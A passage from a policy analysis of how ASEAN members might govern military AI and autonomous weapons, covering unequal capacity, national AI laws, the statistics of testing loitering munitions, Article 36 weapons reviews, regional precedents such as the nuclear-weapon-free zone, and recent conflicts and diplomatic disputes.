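| Myanmar | At most $6.4 billion | 173 | – | CH-3 drones |
| Timor-Leste | At most $6.4 billion | 179 | – | – |

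A dash means there is no clear public information, though a ministry may have a secret policy or weapon. Remote crews normally fly the drones in the last column, so a country that owns them does not necessarily own an autonomous weapon. The index measures governments in general, not their armed forces.

The ranks fall into three groups, with Singapore far ahead, five countries between 34th and 46th, and the other five at 97th or lower. Military spending does not explain the pattern very well. Indonesia spends almost as much on its armed forces as Singapore but ranks 39 places below it, while Thailand ranks higher than Indonesia with a much smaller military budget.

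OECD figures also put Singapore far ahead. It ranked seventh in the world for AI patents per person in 2023, while Malaysia, the next-highest ASEAN country, ranked 34th. Malaysia has attracted the most investment in data centres suited to AI, about $25 billion of a regional total of more than $50 billion. These data centres may help its economy, but they don't provide its navy with people who can test drones.

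The countries with the least capacity have more basic shortages. Only about 34 per cent of people in Timor-Leste used the internet in 2023, according to Fulcrum, and Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar were still working on national AI strategies in early 2026. Their defence ministries would have few civilian specialists to draw on.

### National rules for defence AI

Singapore has the most developed published policy. In a submission to the United Nations, Singapore described four principles that it announced in 2021 after consulting technologists, military planners and lawyers:

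- **Responsible.** Each AI system has a well-defined intended use, and both its developers and its users are responsible for the outcome.
- **Reliable.** Developers test a system to a level appropriate for its intended use and design it to minimise unintended bias.
- **Robust.** They design it to withstand cyber attacks and attempts to fool the AI, and document how they built it so that others can explain its behaviour.
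- **Safe.** The system must not endanger its own platform or the people and equipment around it.

Unlike the ministers' 2025 Joint Statement, the second principle requires testing. But the word "appropriate" leaves the defence establishment to decide how much testing is enough, and Singapore does not say who checks. None of the four principles requires a person to approve an attack.

Singapore has institutions to apply them. GovInsider's *Singapore's defence sector sees more coordinated efforts in AI and cybersecurity* reports that the country's defence technology agency was working with companies and researchers on ways to verify AI-enabled autonomous systems. The armed forces opened an AI centre in 2024. Singapore also set up a joint research laboratory with France in 2023 and signed a statement of intent with the United States on data and AI in 2024, according to MINDEF (2025).

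Malaysia has moved quickly from studying military AI to using it. At the Seoul summit in 2024, its defence minister, Mohamed Khaled Nordin, wanted to assess other countries' results before adopting the technology (The Sun Malaysia's *Malaysia considers, studies use of AI technology in national defence sector*). A year later he said the armed forces were integrating AI into their operations to support faster decisions (Bernama's *Advanced Technologies To Boost MAF Readiness, Match Regional Peers* (2025)). Rules have not kept up, and Stratsea's *Security by Algorithm?* (2026) found that Malaysia had no single strategy for military AI, few specialists in the defence sector and strong competition for them from civilian employers. It also warned that without proper testing, errors in how software ranks threats could build up unnoticed.

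Malaysia's planned AI law would not fill this gap. The government's consultation paper proposes to exempt systems used solely for national defence or security, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). The bill would create a central AI authority whose tasks include supporting testing (Rahmat Lim & Partners, 2026), but the authority would not cover purely military systems. Khaled has suggested that the national defence university could host a centre of excellence for AI and cyber security (Bernama, 2026). If it opens, the centre could test the military's AI systems.

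Vietnam already has such an exemption in force. Its AI law excludes AI activities "dedicated solely to national defense, security, and cipher purposes", according to the translation in VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The provider of a high-risk system outside that exclusion must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, keep logs and design it so that people can oversee it and intervene. The system must be assessed against these requirements before it enters service and again after any significant change. A company selling target-recognition software only to the navy would face none of the requirements that this law could impose on a company selling diagnostic software to a Hanoi hospital. The defence ministry may have its own procedures, but it has not had to publish them.

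The word "solely" matters in both countries because a firm that sells the same software to civilian and military buyers could still have to comply, at least for the civilian version. A navy buying the software could then ask for the firm's assessment. The assessment would be a useful start, but a test of whether software can count cargo ships is weak evidence of whether it can tell a militia boat from a trawler.

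The Philippine defence department is building up its technical capacity. Undersecretary Fabian Pedregosa discussed AI and a new armed forces cyber command with a US official in May 2026 (Manila Bulletin (2026)). The following month the government issued a circular on responsible AI that applies broadly across its agencies, and it expects outside suppliers to meet the same standards (Baker McKenzie (2026)). It is unclear whether the circular covers weapons. *Teodoro asks DND staff to avoid use of AI photo-enhancing apps* reports a more specific defence order, which told soldiers and officials to avoid AI portrait apps because of the risk of identity theft.

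Thailand and Indonesia were still working on civilian AI rules in early 2026. Under Thailand's draft law, the body responsible for each sector would decide which uses are high-risk. If the final law covered defence, the armed forces or their ministry might classify their own systems. Indonesia's framework also works sector by sector, and those identified so far include finance, education and healthcare.

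National laws therefore exclude the same systems as the civilian ASEAN Guide. But a defence ministry could take much of a first draft of its own rules from the Vietnamese law. It would mainly need to replace the civilian assessors with people cleared to see military secrets.

### How the gap gets in the way of agreement

Several of the institutes at Pattaya named unequal capacity as a problem. In NADI's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2025), Lieutenant Colonel Souksan Khaiphom of Laos lists it among ASEAN's main challenges, and the Thai paper warns that unequal adoption could widen "security gaps". Neither argues that rules should wait until capacity is more equal.

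A government with little military AI may fear that rules will make its disadvantage permanent. Suppose ASEAN agreed that nobody could deploy a new autonomous weapon without 300 trials. Singapore could run the trials but Cambodia could not, so the rule would in effect forbid Cambodia from using weapons that its neighbours could deploy. Cambodia's diplomats could fairly call this a rule against poor countries, and they could block it under ASEAN's consensus procedure.

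It is natural for governments in this position to make access to technology a condition for agreement. At the 2024 Seoul summit, the Philippines committed to both equitable access and rules-based governance (Lee-Brago (2024), in *Summit tackles AI integration in military operations*). First Admiral Ruby Alamsyah of Indonesia's defence university, who wanted a binding code, also asked for technology transfer, training and joint development to close the gap. Poorer members would find a code easier to accept if it came with this help.

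Singapore has the most to share of any member, but it does not fully control what it has. Some of its knowledge comes from work with the United States and France, and those governments would probably want a say in whether it was shared with Myanmar's army. Other members own little that they could pass on. At a NADI meeting on defence industries in June 2025, Brigadier General Elphis Rudy of Indonesia's defence university described restrictions on technology transfer and a heavy reliance on imported systems (NADI's *Concretizing Defence Industrial Cooperation in the Height of Geoeconomic Confrontations* (2025)).

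States with more advanced military AI also have reasons to hesitate before agreeing to rules. Limits affect them more because they have systems to restrict. They also risk more by disclosing information, because an enemy can use a weapon's test reports, like its code, to learn how to fool it. Alamsyah acknowledged this tension between secrecy and sharing data.

Vietnam's AI law partly addresses this problem by requiring providers to explain a system's purpose, how it generally works, what kinds of data it uses and how they control its risks, but not to hand over source code or detailed algorithms. A regional rule could ask defence ministries for the same sort of description. Singapore could tell its neighbours that it had tested a drone on small wooden boats at night without revealing what made the drone mistake one for a warship.

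The third obstacle is practical, because a ministry cannot fulfil a duty to test and review weapons without staff who can do the work. If Malaysia, 38th in the world for AI readiness, is short of defence AI specialists, the shortage in Laos must be far worse. A ministry in that position could refuse the duty, or accept it and report the supplier's claims as test results. False test results would be worse for its neighbours than a refusal, because they would believe that somebody had checked the weapon.

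### What it takes to test a munition

Suppose a small navy wants to buy twenty loitering munitions with software that searches for enemy patrol boats. Before deploying them, the navy wants to know how often the software mistakes a fishing boat for a patrol boat.

If the software makes this mistake with 1 per cent of fishing boats, the chance that it classifies *n* boats in a row correctly is 0.99 to the power of *n*. For 299 boats, that chance is just under 5 per cent. If the software classifies 299 fishing boats without an error, the navy can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the true error rate is below 1 per cent, because software with an error rate of 1 per cent or more would get that result by luck less than one time in twenty.

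| Error rate the navy wants to rule out | Trials needed, with no errors |
|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 |
| 5% or more | 59 |
| 1% or more | 299 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 |

The navy cannot do this by firing its munitions. Even if it fired all twenty without a mistake, it would use up its stock and show only that the error rate was below about 14 per cent.

Even 299 trials may be too few. They have to be independent, so 299 pictures of the same trawler on the same afternoon count for little more than one. Trials in clear daylight also don't show how the system performs in rain or darkness, so a navy that wanted the same assurance for day, night, rain and crowded water would need 299 trials in each, or 1,196 in all.

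If the software makes one error, the navy would need 473 trials to support the same claim. Requiring no errors in 299 trials is a harsh standard, because software with a true error rate of 0.5 per cent, half the permitted rate, would still fail about 78 per cent of the time. Deciding in advance how many trials to run and how many errors to allow takes a statistician rather than a bigger budget.

The navy must also decide whether a 1 per cent error rate is low enough. If a munition passed fifty fishing boats during one search, with an independent 1 per cent chance of misidentifying each, it would have about a 40 per cent chance of misidentifying at least one. In crowded water the navy might need a far lower rate, or might have to keep requiring an operator to approve every attack.

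The navy can test recognition without detonating anything by mounting the munition's camera and software on an ordinary aircraft and flying it past real fishing boats. At fifteen boats a day, it would finish 299 in twenty days. This would show whether the software recognises fishing boats, but it would not test the final dive or what happens when an enemy jams the radio link. The navy needs the supplier to provide a version without a warhead that records the camera images and the software's output.

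The supplier should have done many trials already. The navy would want the results, including failures, for the exact software version it is buying, and details of the types of boat and weather in those trials. It would also want notice of every update, because a new version may make different mistakes. These terms have to go into the contract, since a supplier has little reason to volunteer its failures after the sale.

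Simulation can supply many test cases cheaply. A computer could generate 3,000 boats overnight, in every kind of weather, but an error-free run would show only that the software recognises simulated boats. The navy could film 59 real boats, recreate the same scenes in the simulator and compare the software's results on the two sets. If the software made mistakes on the real footage that it did not make on the simulated copies, the navy could not rely on the simulator.

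A shared test centre would help most where several members buy the same weapon. If five navies each flew the weapon past 60 different boats without an error, each could show on its own that the error rate was below 5 per cent. By pooling their 300 trials, they could show that it was below 1 per cent, provided that they all used the same software version. They would also have tested the weapon in five countries' waters.

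Separate ideas for parts of such a centre already exist. At the June 2025 meeting, Erick Nielson Javier of the Philippine defence college proposed voluntary groups for items that several members had already committed to buy. Senior Colonel Vu Cao Dinh of Vietnam pointed to the lack of a joint certification mechanism, and a Thai officer suggested joint research on simulation software because it was not strategically sensitive. Brunei's proposed research consortium could also do the work. Singapore has the most relevant expertise, including a civilian toolkit called AI Verify for checking AI systems against governance principles.

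Secrecy would be the main difficulty. The centre could test only how well a weapon avoids civilian boats and let each navy test its performance against warships. That would remove much of the risk but not all, because an enemy who learned which fishing boats the software never targets might disguise a patrol boat as one.

Cost and delay are lesser problems if the project starts small. ASEAN set up a framework for defence industry collaboration in 2011, but Sabrina Daud of Brunei's defence institute told the same meeting that progress remained limited. The ministers adopted a new concept paper to revive it in October 2025. A permanent centre that depended on this framework might take many years to set up, but a travelling team of six people with a common library of boat footage could begin with the next purchase.

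### Weapons reviews

Test results are also legal evidence. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The duty covers both imported and domestically produced weapons.

A reviewer first asks whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one does for blinding lasers. The reviewer then asks whether the weapon by its nature causes unnecessary suffering or cannot be directed at a specific military target, and next considers how the armed forces intend to use it. The twenty munitions might be lawful in open sea but not near a fishing port, so the reviewer could approve them but restrict where the navy may launch them.

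For an ordinary artillery shell, the reviewer mostly needs to know where it lands and what it does there. For the munitions, the reviewer needs to know how often the software confuses one boat with another, which a lawyer cannot work out from the manual. The review therefore needs an engineer, test data and an officer who knows the waters. A review by the seller's government would be useful evidence, but the buyer would still have a duty to do its own, because it may have joined different treaties and will use the weapon in a different place.

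Six ASEAN members (Brunei, Cambodia, Laos, the Philippines, Timor-Leste and Vietnam) have joined the Protocol, which requires them to conduct reviews. Indonesia, Malaysia, Myanmar, Singapore and Thailand have not.

Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia, the three members with the highest readiness ranks, have no treaty duty to review a new weapon, while Laos and Timor-Leste do. This is almost the reverse of what one would expect from the capacity table. Some lawyers argue that every state must conduct reviews anyway, because it could not otherwise be sure of obeying the law when it uses a weapon. Others dispute that this creates a separate duty. Singapore has endorsed the non-binding Political Declaration, which includes legal reviews as a step states should take.

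The pattern weakens the claim that poor countries will not accept legal duties before they have the means to fulfil them, because several already have. Cambodia and Laos have also joined the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It is much less clear whether they carry out their duties. Article 36 does not require states to publish their reviews, and few governments anywhere do, so outsiders cannot tell whether Laos has ever conducted one.

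A regional agreement could fix part of this fairly cheaply. All eleven members could promise to conduct reviews, use the same list of questions and tell one another when they had finished, without revealing the result. A ministry without a weapons lawyer could borrow one from a neighbour for a few weeks. Timor-Leste may need to review an autonomous weapon only once in a decade, so employing a full team would make little sense.

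### The case for building capacity first

One argument for building capacity first is that governments may otherwise make promises they cannot keep. If five ministries sign a testing rule they cannot carry out, the others will soon notice and may take their own duties less seriously. A government that has never tested such a weapon is also at a disadvantage in negotiations, because its delegates could not tell whether 59 trials or 299 was a reasonable minimum and would have to trust Singapore or a supplier.

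Another argument for reducing the gap first is fairness, since states with strong technical staff would otherwise write rules that suit their own laboratories. Brigadier General Win Bo of Myanmar told the Pattaya meeting that limited funding and infrastructure held some members back, and he wanted joint education and training alongside a shared ethical framework. A few years of joint training would let more governments take part as equals.

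The weakness of this answer is that nobody has said how much capacity would be enough. If Timor-Leste must first catch up with Singapore, the rules will never be agreed. Meanwhile, military spending rose in 2025 by 28 per cent in Indonesia and 27 per cent in Vietnam. Most of that money probably had nothing to do with AI, but every new autonomous system gives more officers a capability to protect in negotiations. Training may lead to further purchases, because a course on using drone swarms would fulfil the ministers' promise just as well as one on testing them.

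### The case for agreeing rules first

Singaporean minister Zaqy Mohamad has made the argument from urgency most clearly. In *Speech by Senior Minister of State for Defence Zaqy Mohamad* (2025), he told a defence conference in Seoul that innovation had outpaced governance and that countries risked escalation without guardrails. He did not propose a binding limit, but his reasoning applies to one, which would be easier to agree on while most members have little to lose from it.

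States that own few autonomous weapons can accept limits more easily than other states. If Laos agreed never to deploy an autonomous weapon that targets people, it would have nothing to scrap and no programme to cancel. It would not need a laboratory to test such weapons either, because it would have promised not to buy them. The same reasoning applies to ASEAN's nuclear-weapon-free zone, which members created by treaty in 1995, when none of them had nuclear weapons to give up.

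The comparison is limited because no member was planning to build a nuclear weapon, whereas several are buying drones. After the fighting in 2025, Cambodia's generals may want to keep the option of acquiring cheap autonomous drones, even if they own nothing that a ban would cover. How much a government gives up by accepting a limit depends on the weapons it expects to need as well as those it already has.

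A ban may also achieve little if the only members to accept it are those with little to give up. The five members with the lowest readiness ranks could all accept one without affecting the weapons most likely to cause an accident at sea. Singapore, Indonesia and Vietnam would also have to agree, and they have more to lose. They would lose the least under a ban confined to weapons that target people.

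The two answers conflict less than they seem to, because different rules need different amounts of capacity. A ministry can obey a ban on one type of weapon, or call a neighbouring state after an accident, with its current staff. Testing and reviewing weapons requires specialists. Governments could agree on those duties now but apply them to each state only when it buys a weapon they cover. Laos would have no such duties until its first purchase, and the purchase budget could include the cost of testing.

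Such a rule would still delay poorer forces more than richer ones, so it would be fair only if the poorer forces could use somebody else's test facilities. This suggests a better bargain than the technology transfer some institutes want. Singapore could lend its neighbours test engineers, footage of boats and lawyers without giving them a weapon or breaking its agreements with Washington and Paris. The neighbours would be able to judge what they buy, and Singapore would have some assurance about drones flying near its shipping lanes. A government that wanted the weapon itself would not be satisfied, but it would have to explain why help with safety was not enough.

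### Evidence that would decide between them

Defence budgets and readiness ranks are not enough to decide whether ASEAN should reduce unequal capacity or agree on rules first. The most useful missing figure is how many weapons with an autonomous mode each member owns or has ordered. If seven or eight members have none, a narrow ban should be easy to agree on, and delay would be a mistake. If most already have dozens, the easiest time to agree on a ban has passed, and help with testing the weapons safely becomes more urgent.

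ASEAN also has no count of the staff who can design a weapons test or conduct a legal review. Each ministry could report how many it has, and how many reviews it finished in the past five years. Reports from the six parties to Additional Protocol I would be especially informative. If only those with trained staff conduct reviews, then fulfilling the duty to review weapons depends on capacity. If none of the six conduct them, the problem is political will, and more training would not solve it.

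A trial would be more informative than either figure. Singapore and two of the less prepared ministries could each review the same surveillance drone, using a shared questionnaire and the same 300 boat images. If the smaller teams, with one visiting engineer, reached sound conclusions within three months, the case for building capacity first would be much weaker, because a small amount of help would have been enough. If they could not finish, or approved a drone with faults that the organisers had planted, a testing duty would have to wait until they were able to do the work, or be assigned to a regional team.

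Finally, the ADMM's officials could put the same draft rule to all eleven ministries twice, first on its own and then with free access to a test team. Refusing only the first version would show that a ministry's real objection was capacity, while refusing both would probably mean that it wants to keep the weapon.

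## Whether a regional rule would be kept

A ministry that can follow a rule may still choose not to. ASEAN members' record on earlier promises about weapons and how their forces behave gives some idea of how they would treat a promise on military AI.

| Agreement | How long it took | Legal force | Checks on compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-weapon-free zone | 24 years from a 1971 declaration to the 1995 treaty, then 15 months to enter into force | Binding | International safeguards, reports, fact-finding missions |
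| Protocol for the five nuclear powers | Open since 1995, no signatures by April 2026 | Binding on any power that ratifies | Special meeting of ASEAN's commission after a breach |
| UN cyber norms | ASEAN endorsed them in 2018, three years after UN experts wrote them | Voluntary | Each government assesses itself |
| Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea | More than ten years of naval talks, ending in 2014 | Voluntary | None |
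| Guidelines for Air Military Encounters | Adopted in 2018, within one country's year as chair | Voluntary | None |

### The nuclear-weapon-free zone

The treaty that Ngô took as a model for autonomous weapons is stricter than most of what ASEAN does. Under the text in the Centre for International Law's *1995 Treaty on the Southeast Asia Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone* (1995), members may not develop, acquire, station, test or use nuclear weapons, or let another state station or test them on their territory. No member can exempt itself from an article by making a reservation.

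Each member must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, apply safeguards to its civilian nuclear work. A government that suspects a neighbour can demand an explanation or request a fact-finding mission. Senior officials from all the members decide on the request, and if they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, so the suspected government has no veto. If it refuses to correct a breach, the foreign ministers can take the matter to the UN Security Council.

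No member has acquired a nuclear weapon, but none had been planning to, and members have hardly tested the procedure for suspected breaches. In 2010 the press alleged that Myanmar was seeking nuclear technology with North Korean help, which Myanmar denied. The allegations were an obvious reason to send a fact-finding mission, but ASEAN is not known to have sent one.

The treaty has influenced outside powers much less. Its protocol asks China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons within the zone, according to the text published by FAS, an American scientists' group. ASEAN's *Treaty on the Southeast Asia Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone* gives several reasons why none has signed. The zone includes continental shelves and exclusive economic zones, whose limits in the South China Sea are unclear. The protocol might also restrict the passage of nuclear-powered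 ships, and it would stop a power from firing nuclear weapons from inside the zone at targets outside it.

The nuclear powers' expressions of goodwill have not led to signatures. China has said since 1999 that it is ready to sign, according to Fulcrum's *Why China Supports the Southeast Asia Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone*. In 2016 all five powers said they were ready to sign "at the soonest possible time", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2017), an American think tank. In July 2025 Malaysia's foreign minister said that China and Russia were ready and the United States was still reviewing the treaty (Bernama's *China Willing To Sign SEANWFZ Treaty Without Reservation*). In April 2026 the status page in *Southeast Asian Nuclear-Weapon-Free-Zone (SEANWFZ) Treaty (Bangkok Treaty)*, published by the American non-profit NTI, still showed no signature by a nuclear power. ASEAN names Russia, France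 and Britain as the powers with reservations, while NTI mainly blames American and French objections.

In the treaty, ASEAN's members accepted a legal prohibition, outside inspectors and majority voting on a matter of national security, so it is good evidence for supporters of binding limits. It does little to support Ngô's hope that outside powers would come to respect a regional rule on autonomous weapons.

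The comparison with software also fails because software is harder to inspect. The IAEA can weigh nuclear material and seal a store, and if a government diverts some, the accounts no longer balance. Copying a drone's autonomous mode onto another drone creates no such discrepancy. ASEAN could also rely on the IAEA, which had existed for decades, but there is no similar inspectorate for military software.

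### The cyber norms

In 2015 a UN expert group wrote eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. For example, a state should not damage another's critical infrastructure or attack its computer emergency response teams, and it should answer reasonable requests for help. In 2018 ASEAN's cyber security ministers endorsed all eleven in principle, making ASEAN the first regional organisation to do so.

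ASEAN has been slower to carry out the norms. It completed a checklist of practical steps for them in 2024, six years after endorsing them. At the same pace, a checklist for the defence ministers' 2025 statement on AI would be ready in 2031. The armed forces are further behind. In July 2026, Singapore was still planning to turn the results of military workshops on the norms into guidelines.

Supporters of voluntary principles can fairly say that the norms gave governments a starting point, and that few would have signed a cyber treaty in 2018. The checklist also helps poorer governments see what they lack. But it is hard to tell whether any ASEAN member has refrained from a cyber operation because of the norms. Governments rarely admit to such operations, and victims often cannot prove who was responsible.

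The cyber norms are the only precedent that deals with software, but they concern harm to someone else's systems. A hospital whose computers have locked up knows something has happened, even if it cannot identify the attacker, but a government whose patrol boat has been hit by a drone cannot tell from the damage whether an operator approved the strike. A norm on human supervision would therefore be harder to monitor than most of the cyber norms.

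### Encounters at sea and in the air

Navies from 21 countries, including China and the United States, adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea in 2014. Under the code, captains use a common set of short signals and should avoid aiming guns, missiles or fire-control radars at other ships. ASEAN and China agreed in 2016 to apply it in the South China Sea. The ADMM adopted similar guidelines for military aircraft in 2018, under which crews should keep a safe distance, communicate clearly and avoid provocative behaviour. The ministers added guidelines for maritime interaction in 2019.

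Navies now use the sea code routinely and rehearse its signals in joint exercises. But the code is meant for unplanned encounters, and it has not prevented deliberate pressure. In April 2020 the Philippine military said that a Chinese warship had aimed its gun-control radar at a Philippine corvette two months earlier, which the code discourages. Many confrontations in the South China Sea also involve coast guards, which the code does not cover. In August 2025 a Chinese warship collided with a Chinese coast guard ship while both were chasing a Philippine coast guard vessel.

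These agreements support the case for a regional code on military AI. They are voluntary, but they describe conduct precisely enough for a captain to follow them and for another captain to notice a breach. The air guidelines also show that the defence ministers can agree on such a text within a year.

An uncrewed boat would create problems that the drafters did not have to solve. It may have nobody aboard to answer a signal, and the other captain may not know whom to call. If a sailor points a gun at a passing ship, its crew can reasonably take that as a threat. Aiming is a less useful test of a threat when the gun is on an automatic mount, which might swing towards every object it tracks. An updated code could call for navies to keep such mounts from following nearby ships in peacetime and to have uncrewed vessels broadcast a contact for their operator.

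### The fighting between Thailand and Cambodia

The region's most serious recent test came on land in July 2025, when Thailand and Cambodia fought for five days over disputed parts of their border, with artillery, rockets and Thai air strikes. Dozens of people died and about 300,000 fled. Malaysia, as ASEAN's chair, hosted the talks that produced a ceasefire, and in October the two governments signed the Kuala Lumpur Peace Accord. Malay Mail (2025) reported that ASEAN's defence ministers welcomed both the accord and an ASEAN Observer Team that was to oversee the ceasefire.

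Thailand suspended the accord within weeks, after a landmine injured Thai soldiers. Heavy fighting resumed in early December and lasted until another ceasefire on 27 December. In November 2026 ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, warned that the truce could still collapse unless the two sides stepped up their negotiations, according to The Star's *Asean sec-gen warns of renewed Thai-Cambodian clashes* (2026).

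Both armies used drones. In July, Thai forces released footage of drones dropping munitions, and in December they accused Cambodia of attacking with drones that explode on impact. A remote pilot watching a video feed can carry out both kinds of attack, and public reports have not established that either army let software choose a target. Fact-checkers did document the use of AI to make fake pictures and videos of the fighting, which spread online.

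Even ordinary drones put the ceasefire at risk. Two days after the December truce began, the Thai army said it had detected more than 250 drones flying in from Cambodia the previous night, and called this a violation. Cambodia's foreign minister described it as a small issue that the two sides had discussed. Abdul Rahman hopes joint exercises will lead to notice of drone flights near borders. Such notice would have been useful here, if both armies had been willing to give it.

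The fighting between Thailand and Cambodia is a problem for all three approaches. The two countries had attended the same defence meetings for years, had long ago renounced by treaty the use of force against each other, and had signed a specific accord in October, but they fought anyway. A rule on AI could still limit what the two armies do to each other in a war, as international humanitarian law is supposed to, but its drafters should not assume that the parties will be on good terms when they need it.

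ASEAN's observers depend on the two governments for access, and they can see whether an army has withdrawn its artillery but not whether a pilot or a program is guiding a drone. If ASEAN wanted them to check a rule on autonomous weapons, it would have to give them access to wreckage and mission records, and to someone who could interpret that evidence.

### Myanmar's war

Drones have played a larger part in Myanmar, where the armed forces seized power in February 2021. Resistance fighters adapted commercial and agricultural drones to drop home-made bombs, and an alliance of ethnic armed groups used large numbers of drones in an offensive that began in October 2023. The military responded with its own drones and with jammers.

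Nearly all documented drone use by armed groups is remote control, sometimes with automatic features. A commercial drone can hover or follow a programmed route by itself, but these features do not select targets. Jamming could change this, because a group that keeps losing its radio link has a strong reason to fit software that guides the drone through the last few hundred metres. An ASEAN rule would have little influence on armed groups, since they do not take part in ASEAN meetings. They are bound by the law of armed conflict, so a government negotiating with them could ask them to promise separately not to use weapons that target people autonomously.

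ASEAN's peace plan for Myanmar is a discouraging precedent. In April 2021 its leaders agreed on five points, including an immediate end to violence, at a meeting that the head of the junta attended, but the war went on. More than five years later, the leaders were still reaffirming the plan, according to AsiaOne's *ASEAN to continue 'constructive and principled engagement' with Myanmar* (2026).

ASEAN did penalize Myanmar. Since late 2021 it has generally kept the country's political leaders out of its summits and foreign ministers' meetings and accepted only officials in their place. A permanent secretary led Myanmar's delegation to the foreign ministers' meetings in July 2026 (Myanmar Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Myanmar delegation led by Permanent Secretary of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs*, 2026). In November ASEAN's leaders agreed on "calibrated engagement" with the post-coup government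 (The New Indian Express, *ASEAN seeks 'calibrated engagement' with Myanmar*, 2026). Exclusion has embarrassed the generals without changing how they fight, so the threat of it would probably not make them obey a rule on drones.

The limits on representation need not stop ASEAN from making such a rule. The same delegation attended the commission that oversees the nuclear-weapon-free zone, and a Myanmar brigadier general spoke at the Pattaya meeting on AI. It is harder to know whether the officers who command the drones would respect a civil servant's consent. Other members might also hesitate to sign an agreement on the humane use of weapons with a government whose air force bombs its own towns.

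### Suppliers and their software

A government can also break a rule without intending to. *Emerging Military Technologies in the U.S.–China Rivalry*, by Aman, Roslam and Krishnan (2026) of Malaysia's defence university, describes a risk of "technology entrapment", in which a country depends on foreign suppliers for maintenance, software updates and data management. It also warns of hidden access points in imported systems and tampering along the supply chain.

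Suppose ASEAN's members agree that a loitering munition must abandon its attack when it loses contact with its operator, and Malaysia buys munitions that comply. Two years later the supplier sends an update that lets the munitions continue towards the last target they recognised, and describes this in the release notes as "improved resistance to jamming". Malaysia's officers, who cannot read the code, install the update. Malaysia is now in breach of the rule, and its officers may find out only after an accident.

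A navy that buys from several countries faces this problem with each supplier. Aman and colleagues argue that American technology tends to come with American standards and rules, while Chinese technology often comes with fewer conditions. Indonesia has Chinese CH-4 drones and has ordered Turkish Ankas, so its officers may have to apply one regional rule to systems built on different assumptions about what an operator should approve.

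Dependence on suppliers could also help enforce a rule. A supplier that accepted ASEAN's standard could refuse to install a prohibited mode or withhold updates from a customer that had altered the software. It would have more practical power over a drone than any ASEAN body has. But the supplier's government might use the same power in a dispute unrelated to AI, which is the dependence the Pattaya participants feared.

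### The South China Sea and the American proposal

Rivalry at sea gives some members a reason to avoid committing to limits on military AI. In July 2026 the United States condemned "dangerous" Chinese actions after a clash in the South China Sea, according to Arab News' *ASEAN ministers voice serious concern over Middle East situation* (2026). Chinese state media outlet Global Times' *China, ASEAN push for cooperation, COC progress amid Philippines-provoked frictions* (2026) called Philippine conduct near Second Thomas Shoal a provocation and quoted China's foreign minister warning outsiders not to meddle.

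The code of conduct that ASEAN and China have been negotiating for more than two decades also missed its latest deadline. By mid-November the two sides had provisionally agreed on about 80 per cent of the draft (AsiaOne, 2026, *ASEAN, China fail to conclude South China Sea code of conduct*). The unresolved issues included whether the code would be legally binding and which waters it would cover (Cepeda, 2026, *ASEAN-China sea code still elusive despite earlier commitment to conclude by end-2026*), so the percentage is a poor guide to how close the parties are. Drafters of an AI code could just as easily agree on 80 per cent of the text without settling its legal force or the definition of an autonomous weapon.

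In Cebu on 28 October, US Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed a different sort of arrangement, a "practical framework" to guide defence cooperation with ASEAN over several years, timed for the fiftieth anniversary of US-ASEAN relations in 2027 (Angeles (2026), in *U.S. pursues new defense cooperation framework*). He spoke of monitoring the seas, helping armed forces operate together and building closer ties between navies.

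Washington had given no further details of the proposed US-ASEAN defence framework by early November. *Singapore to steer ‘mutually beneficial’ US-ASEAN defence framework amid regional sensitivities* (Cepeda, 2026) reports that Singapore's defence ministry looked forward to facilitating the proposal as chair, alongside cooperation with other partners. Malaysia welcomed it but said its approach had never been about choosing sides. Thailand wanted it to complement ASEAN's own meetings and not cause "further divisions". Indonesia had not responded publicly. Gregory Poling, an American analyst, guessed that the framework would tie together existing programmes for training, arms sales and capacity building.

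Such programmes could affect how ASEAN forces use AI, although nothing in the proposal as reported concerns it. If American instructors teach Philippine crews to supervise a drone, the crews will learn American procedures. These might be good, since Washington promotes voluntary standards for military AI. The United States could also offer test data and legal training along with the equipment, which would help smaller ministries more than holding another symposium would.

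A rule on human supervision could look like part of an American project, and governments close to Beijing might then refuse it whatever it contained. The United States also opposes starting treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons, so members that wanted American help might drop binding limits to avoid an argument. Singapore could reduce both risks by keeping the AI text in the ADMM, where only ASEAN's members decide, and using the framework to pay for training.

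### The quarrel at Cebu

A day after Hegseth's proposal, China sent only its defence attaché to the ADMM-Plus meeting. The two governments gave very different explanations.

China's defence ministry said that the Philippines had let certain politicians abuse the meeting and had put many obstacles in the way of Chinese participation. Its spokesperson, Zhang Xiaogang, added that most ASEAN countries had questioned or opposed this. *How the Philippines put up barriers to China's participation in ADMM-Plus* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, also says that Philippine officials were reluctant to invite China during the preparatory meetings, sent the invitation less than a week beforehand and treated China differently over registration and protocol. Much of this account comes from unnamed sources.

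The Philippines rejected the accusation (Ariffin, 2026, *Philippines rejects China's claim that it imposed 'obstacles' to ASEAN defence meeting*). Its defence ministry said it had invited China's defence ministry. Defence secretary Gilberto Teodoro told journalists that the complaint was "China's position, it is not ASEAN's position", and that other members would have told him if they agreed with it.

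The two accounts agree that China received an invitation but disagree about when and on what terms. The date on the letter would settle part of the dispute. The claim about other ASEAN governments is weaker, because Global Times acknowledges that it could not verify whether any had objected to Teodoro. It reports that nine countries sent no defence minister, including Indonesia, Thailand, Cambodia, Russia and the United States, and quotes a Chinese analyst who reads this as silent protest. But ministers miss meetings for many reasons, and protest is an unlikely one for the United States, whose defence secretary was in the Philippines that week for other meetings with ASEAN ministers.

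Whoever was at fault, an attaché has no authority to negotiate a rule for China's navy. The quarrel makes the ADMM-Plus an unreliable place to begin, since a dispute over one ship or one invitation can lower the level of the whole meeting. It is weaker evidence against the ADMM itself, which had met the day before without the outside powers.

### Making a rule easier to keep

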